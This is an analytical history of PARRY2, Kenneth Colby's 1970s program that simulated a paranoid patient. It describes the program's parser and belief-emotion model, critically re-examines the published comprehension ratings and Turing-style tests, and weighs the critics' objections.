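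The parser has a last-resort pattern for questions unrelated to anything the patient has said or anything his makers expected a doctor to ask. When the more specific patterns fail, this one lets the program register that the doctor has raised an outside subject, without interpreting what was said about it. The program then shows what the group called ununderstanding instead of a possible misunderstanding, which is acceptable from a patient with other things on his mind. A pattern this broad may also catch a relevant question that the doctor worded in an unforeseen way, and the patient would then brush off something he should have been able to answer.

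### What the program did with the meaning

The parser passes its result to the interpretation-action module, which holds the patient's beliefs, emotions and intentions and selects his replies. In December 1974 the recognizer passed on a pointer, the doctor's words with their dictionary translations, and the number of words it had respelled or failed to recognize.

The response side of the program used the number of unknown and misspelled words to set its confidence in the result. This addressed a weakness in the matcher, which could report a perfect match after discarding half the sentence. It would not help with the question about the landlord's occupation, because "What is your current occupation?" and "What is your landlord's occupation?" each contain one unknown word and would get the same confidence.

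The program used the doctor's words to judge his tone. If he asked, "How do you like the lousy hospital?", the recognizer would usually ignore "lousy" because it had little to do with the facts he wanted. The response side then used the word as a sign of hostility, so it could still affect the reply.

The program then adjusted about 50 beliefs, most of them about the doctor and how the interview was going. Each had a truth value from 0 (no information) to 10 (enough evidence to treat it as true). "The interviewer wants to help me" and "The interviewer does not want to help me" were separate beliefs with separate values. A kind remark could raise the first without lowering the second, so the patient did not forget an earlier slight. Changes in belief could raise or lower his anger, fear and shame. The program derived an intention from his emotions and beliefs, then a reply from that intention.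 Faught and colleagues wanted the patient's emotions to motivate each reply, with the doctor's latest question as only one influence on those emotions.

By 1977 Faught had rebuilt this part out of production rules, which have the form "if these conditions hold, do this". Rules called interpretation patterns recognize what kind of situation the patient is in, and rules called action patterns specify what he might do about it. The conditions can include what the doctor has typed, what the patient already believes and how strong his emotions are. There were now six emotions. In each cycle the program finds all the rules whose conditions hold and carries out the action with the most emotion behind it.

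Above these rules is what Faught called a meta-system, a second set of processes that monitors the first. It runs when the ordinary rules fail to find a suitable action and while the program is waiting for the doctor to type. According to Colby, it judged how well the rest of the module was achieving the patient's aims.

The program treats "Are you sick?" as an ordinary question about Frank's health if his shame is low, and as an insult if it is high. Because the wording is the same in both cases, further analysis of the grammar could not decide between the two readings, so the program needs these additional steps after it has recognized a sentence.

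Colby's theory of paranoia explains why shame should have this effect. In the theory, a person in the paranoid mode searches what he hears for any suggestion that he is inadequate. When he finds one, he imagines accepting it. If he expects to feel humiliated, as he would by admitting that he was sick, he rejects the idea. He then imagines that somebody else is at fault, expects no humiliation, and acts on that belief, for example by treating the doctor who asked about his health as a man who insults his patients.

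The programmers had written special procedures for paranoia in earlier versions. Faught tried to get the same behavior from the ordinary rules, and concluded that paranoia could be explained as an extremely skewed use of normal processes. If that is right, the insult comes from a bad conclusion about the man who asked the question, not from a peculiar way of understanding English. Frank's program recognizes the question much as anyone would.

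This partly resolves a difficulty with the 1973 idiolect idea, which made it hard to distinguish a symptom from a program failure. A programmer can now check the meaning pointer. If the parser correctly labels "Are you sick?" as a question about the patient's health and Frank takes offense, his reaction comes from the theory of paranoia. If the parser labels "How old is your mother?" as a question about Frank's own age, the parser has failed. The distinction is not perfectly clean, because the parser relies on the patient's recent replies to interpret pronouns. The psychiatrist at the teletype could not make this check because he saw only the reply.

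## How well PARRY2 understood its interviewers, and what critics said

The people who rated PARRY's comprehension saw only what the interviewer typed and what PARRY answered, so they had to judge from the answer whether the program had understood.

Colby's group first collected such ratings for PARRY1. Psychiatrists interviewed the program and some paranoid patients, and other psychiatrists read the transcripts. Neither group knew that one of the interviewees was a program. The readers scored each exchange (one remark by the doctor and the reply) for "linguistic noncomprehension" on a scale from 0 (none) to 9. The patients averaged 0.74 and PARRY1 averaged 2.22, three times as much. According to *How to Measure Improvement of a Simulation Model* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues, 1974), PARRY1 recognized the topic but too little of what the doctor was saying about it. Its answer to "How old is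 your mother?" was an error of that kind.

### PARRY1 against PARRY2

In a direct comparison described in the same draft, five clinicians interviewed both versions without knowing which was which, and all five said that PARRY2 understood more. To get a more precise estimate, the group paid 19 graduate students to read the ten transcripts and score every exchange on the question "Did the patient understand what the doctor said?" This time a high score meant better understanding. The students also scored the eight older interviews that psychiatrists had held with PARRY1 and with patients.

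| Interviewee | Mean comprehension score (0 to 9) |
|---|---|
| PARRY1, older interviews | 5.19 |
| PARRY1, new interviews | 5.26 |
| PARRY2, new interviews | 5.48 |
| Paranoid patients, older interviews | 7.42 |

PARRY2 scored less than a quarter of a point higher than PARRY1. The patients still scored almost two points higher than PARRY2, so the redesign had closed about a tenth of the gap. That is a disappointing improvement for a new matching procedure and some 2,200 patterns. Different doctors had interviewed PARRY2 and the patients, which could have distorted the comparison, but PARRY1 scored about the same in both sets of interviews, so the change of doctors probably did not make much difference.

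The students' ratings do not clearly show an improvement. Colby and colleagues call the gain significant at the 0.05 level, meaning that chance alone would produce a gain at least that large less than one time in twenty. They report a *t* value of 1.0935, which is the difference between the two averages divided by its standard error, a measure of how much that difference would vary by chance. A one-tailed test at this level requires a *t* of about 1.65 or more. Chance alone would produce a *t* of 1.09 or more roughly one time in seven.

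The printed value might be a misprint. But the draft gives a standard error of about 0.15 for the difference between PARRY1's two scores, and if the same figure applied here, *t* would be about 1.5, still too low for significance. In *Ten Criticisms of PARRY*, Colby (1974) repeated the claim of significance and accidentally strengthened it by writing "0.05%" (one in two thousand) where the draft has 0.05.

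The clinicians' verdict is better evidence, because if all five had been guessing between two versions, they would all have chosen PARRY2 only one time in 32. So PARRY2 probably understood more than PARRY1, though the students' scores suggest the improvement was small.

To find the cause of the remaining failures, the group then went through every exchange with an average score of 5 or less. In some, PARRY2 had recognized the pattern, but a programmer had pointed it to the wrong response function. In the others, it had not recognized the pattern. A wrong pointer takes a minute to fix and is no argument against pattern-matching, but many unrecognized sentences would suggest that interviewers could keep inventing wordings faster than the group could store them. The draft has placeholders where the two counts should be. The group corrected the pointers and repeated the experiment with five new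 clinicians, but the draft stops at the heading "Experiment 2".

Neither category fits a question like "What is your landlord's occupation?", which PARRY2 could reduce to a stored pattern with a correct pointer and still get wrong. An analysis limited to low-scoring exchanges could also miss errors that produced a plausible answer. For example, if PARRY2 misunderstood a question about where the patient's brother lives but answered "Palo Alto", a student would have no reason to mark the answer down.

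### What the ratings measured

Another limit of the method is that a student reading a patient's evasive answer may well conclude that the patient did not understand the question. Paranoid patients dodge questions and answer beside the point, and the patients scored 7.42 out of 9 even though they presumably understood nearly everything the doctors typed. A program that understood everything but answered like a convincingly paranoid patient would lose points in the same way. The target for PARRY2 was therefore somewhere near 7.4, and Colby and colleagues admitted that nobody knew how close to a patient's score a simulation should come.

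Psychiatrists seem to have rated comprehension more generously than students did. If we subtract the psychiatrists' noncomprehension scores from 9, so that higher means better understanding, PARRY1 gets 6.78 and the patients get 8.26. The students' ratings of the older interviews were 5.19 for PARRY1 and 7.42 for the patients. The two groups answered differently worded questions, so we can't compare the numbers closely. The draft states that the students' ratings confirm the psychiatrists', followed by a note to one of its authors, "Frank---how does it?" They do confirm that the patients were well ahead of PARRY1, though the gap was about 1.5 points for the psychiatrists and 2.2 for the students.

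One possible explanation is that psychiatrists have more ways to excuse a strange reply. They have met patients who change the subject when asked about their family, so they may count such a reply as a symptom, while a student would count it as a failure to understand.

### Passing for a patient

PARRY is better known for tests in which judges tried to tell it from a real patient. Colby and Hilf (1972) reported that neither psychiatrists nor computer scientists could do so. Such tests are variations on the mathematician Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether an interrogator could distinguish it from a person.

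We can learn little about comprehension from these results. The judges in 1972 were testing PARRY1, not PARRY2. They could not pick it out, but psychiatrists who rated its comprehension exchange by exchange placed it clearly below the patients. Both results can be true because a judge deciding whether an interviewee is a patient can attribute a poor answer to paranoia, while a psychiatrist rating comprehension has to score it.

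Colby thought the question "person or machine?" was a poor test. He wrote that nobody had worked out what marks human behavior over a teletype, so "almost anything is accepted as being human". His group preferred ratings on separate scales, because a programmer can learn what to improve from a comprehension score but not from a judge's wrong guess.

The group nevertheless returned to the question with PARRY2, in a test that Jon Heiser, Colby, Faught and Parkison published in 1980. Psychiatrists interviewed the program and one patient. Colby's 1981 article mentions five psychiatrists but reports five right conclusions and five wrong ones. Most likely, each psychiatrist gave two verdicts, one for each interview. If so, at least one gave the same verdict on both. A psychiatrist who called one interviewee the patient and the other the program would have been right twice or wrong twice, so if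 all five had done this, the total number of right verdicts would have been even.

Five correct verdicts out of ten is what guessing would produce on average, but ten verdicts are too few to show that the psychiatrists were only guessing. Even if the verdicts were independent, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19 to 81 percent. Judges who were right 70 percent of the time would get five or fewer out of ten about one time in seven. The test also used only one patient. If he was unusually evasive or terse, the program would have looked more human beside him than beside someone else.

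### Linguistic naivety

In *Ten Criticisms of PARRY*, Colby answered objections that colleagues, associates and students had made to the program. He did not name the critics, and he selected and worded the objections himself, so we have only his version of their case. He did include objections that were difficult to answer.

One objection was that PARRY only matched patterns and was therefore linguistically naive. Colby agreed that it used no grammar. He repeated his group's argument that parsers were too fragile for live interviews, and said again that the group was not proposing a theory of language. He wrote that pattern-matching had proved "adequate for our purposes", which were to produce a patient whom judges would find convincing.

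The disclaimer answers the complaint that PARRY was a poor theory of language, but Colby's reply is weaker as a defense of the method. He still had no results from a parser on the same interviews, and "adequate" is generous given how far PARRY2's comprehension score, reported in the same document, fell short of the patients'. The method was adequate for simulating a patient whom psychiatrists would take for paranoid, but PARRY1 could already do that.

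When the group later added a parser, it in effect accepted that PARRY2 had needed more grammar.

A related criticism was that PARRY merely reacted to a stimulus without thinking. Colby conceded that in early versions "Hello" simply produced "Hi". By 1974 the reply also depended on the patient's state of mind, including his view of how competent and helpful the interviewer was. But this state affected the reply only after the matcher had processed the question, so it could not correct a faulty match.

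### Knowledge and illusion

Other critics called PARRY's performance a conjurer's trick. They argued that people assume a great deal about anyone who answers a few questions well, and so credited the program with knowledge it did not have. Colby answered that a model of a paranoid patient has to model being paranoid, being a patient and being a person. He thought PARRY did reasonably well at the first two but failed at the third because it knew too little.

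Colby did not think that loading the database with facts would fix this. Other programs had shown that adding facts could make performance worse if the algorithm stayed the same. How a program organized its facts and what its rules did with them mattered more. He was also impatient with critics who would deny that a program "knows" a topic even if it could answer fifty questions about it using simple rewrite rules.

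The critics had a point here. A man who knows he is 28 can work out whether he is over thirty, but a program that has only stored answers can answer that question only if someone foresaw it. In 1973 Colby's group had itself listed making ordinary deductions as part of understanding, and fifty stored answers do not give a program that ability. They may still be enough for an interview in which doctors ask roughly the same fifty questions.

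### Prewritten replies

The sixth criticism, which Colby called "weighty", was that PARRY's replies alone may have produced the diagnosis, because the programmers had written them in advance and they sounded paranoid. The theory of humiliation would then be unnecessary.

Colby answered that a program must still choose the right sentence. His group had tested what happens when it doesn't by having psychiatrists rate a version of the program that picked its replies at random. On a scale of "thought disorder" from 0 to 9, the random version averaged 5.94, PARRY 3.78 and the patients 2.99. Choosing replies by rule therefore closed almost three quarters of the gap between the random version and the patients.

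This is good evidence that the replies alone were not enough, but it does not support the theory of humiliation, because almost any method that kept the patient on the subject should beat random choice. A better comparison would have removed only the rules based on humiliation and kept the recognizer and the list of replies. If psychiatrists had found that version just as paranoid, the critics would have been right about the theory, even though the program needed to recognize the questions.

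Prewritten replies also make the comprehension scores harder to interpret. Because they are fluent English, they may make the patient seem to have understood more than he did. They can also hide correct understanding. If the program correctly recognizes a question about how far Frank went in school, but the nearest available sentence says only that he did not like school, a reader would probably give the exchange a low comprehension score, even though the program only lacked a suitable sentence. Colby counted the generation of English among the model's major shortcomings. He would have preferred to build replies word by word or segment by segment, as long as the rules of the paranoid mode guided the process, but little was known about how to do this in a patient's characteristic style.

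### Use outside the interview

Colby proposed that medical students and psychiatric residents practice on PARRY before interviewing patients. They could learn which remarks make a patient withhold information or end the conversation. Misunderstandings do more harm in this use than a low score suggests, because if the program misreads a harmless question as an insult, the student learns to avoid one that would not have upset a real patient. A teacher who could see how the program interpreted each remark could catch such errors, but a student practicing alone could not.

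Some critics thought the whole program was ad hoc, built to fit a limited set of cases. Colby replied that at least the language recognizer was somewhat general, because any "host" system that takes English input could use the same processes.

This is true of the procedure, which would work as well in a program for a liquor store as in a psychiatric interview. The dictionary would have to be replaced, because it translates "gin" as BEER and the store's program would need to tell them apart. The store would need its own synonyms and patterns, which a programmer would have to collect from conversations with customers. Collecting such material was probably most of the work that went into PARRY2's recognizer. Others did find something to reuse in PARRY's parsing, as Moore's 1983 dialogue program shows.

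Interviewers could attribute PARRY2's odd replies to Frank's paranoia, but a store's program would also lose that excuse. Where Frank changed the subject, the program would have to ask the customer to rephrase, which is acceptable now and then but not for a large share of sentences. If it misread an order without asking, the customer would get the wrong bottle.
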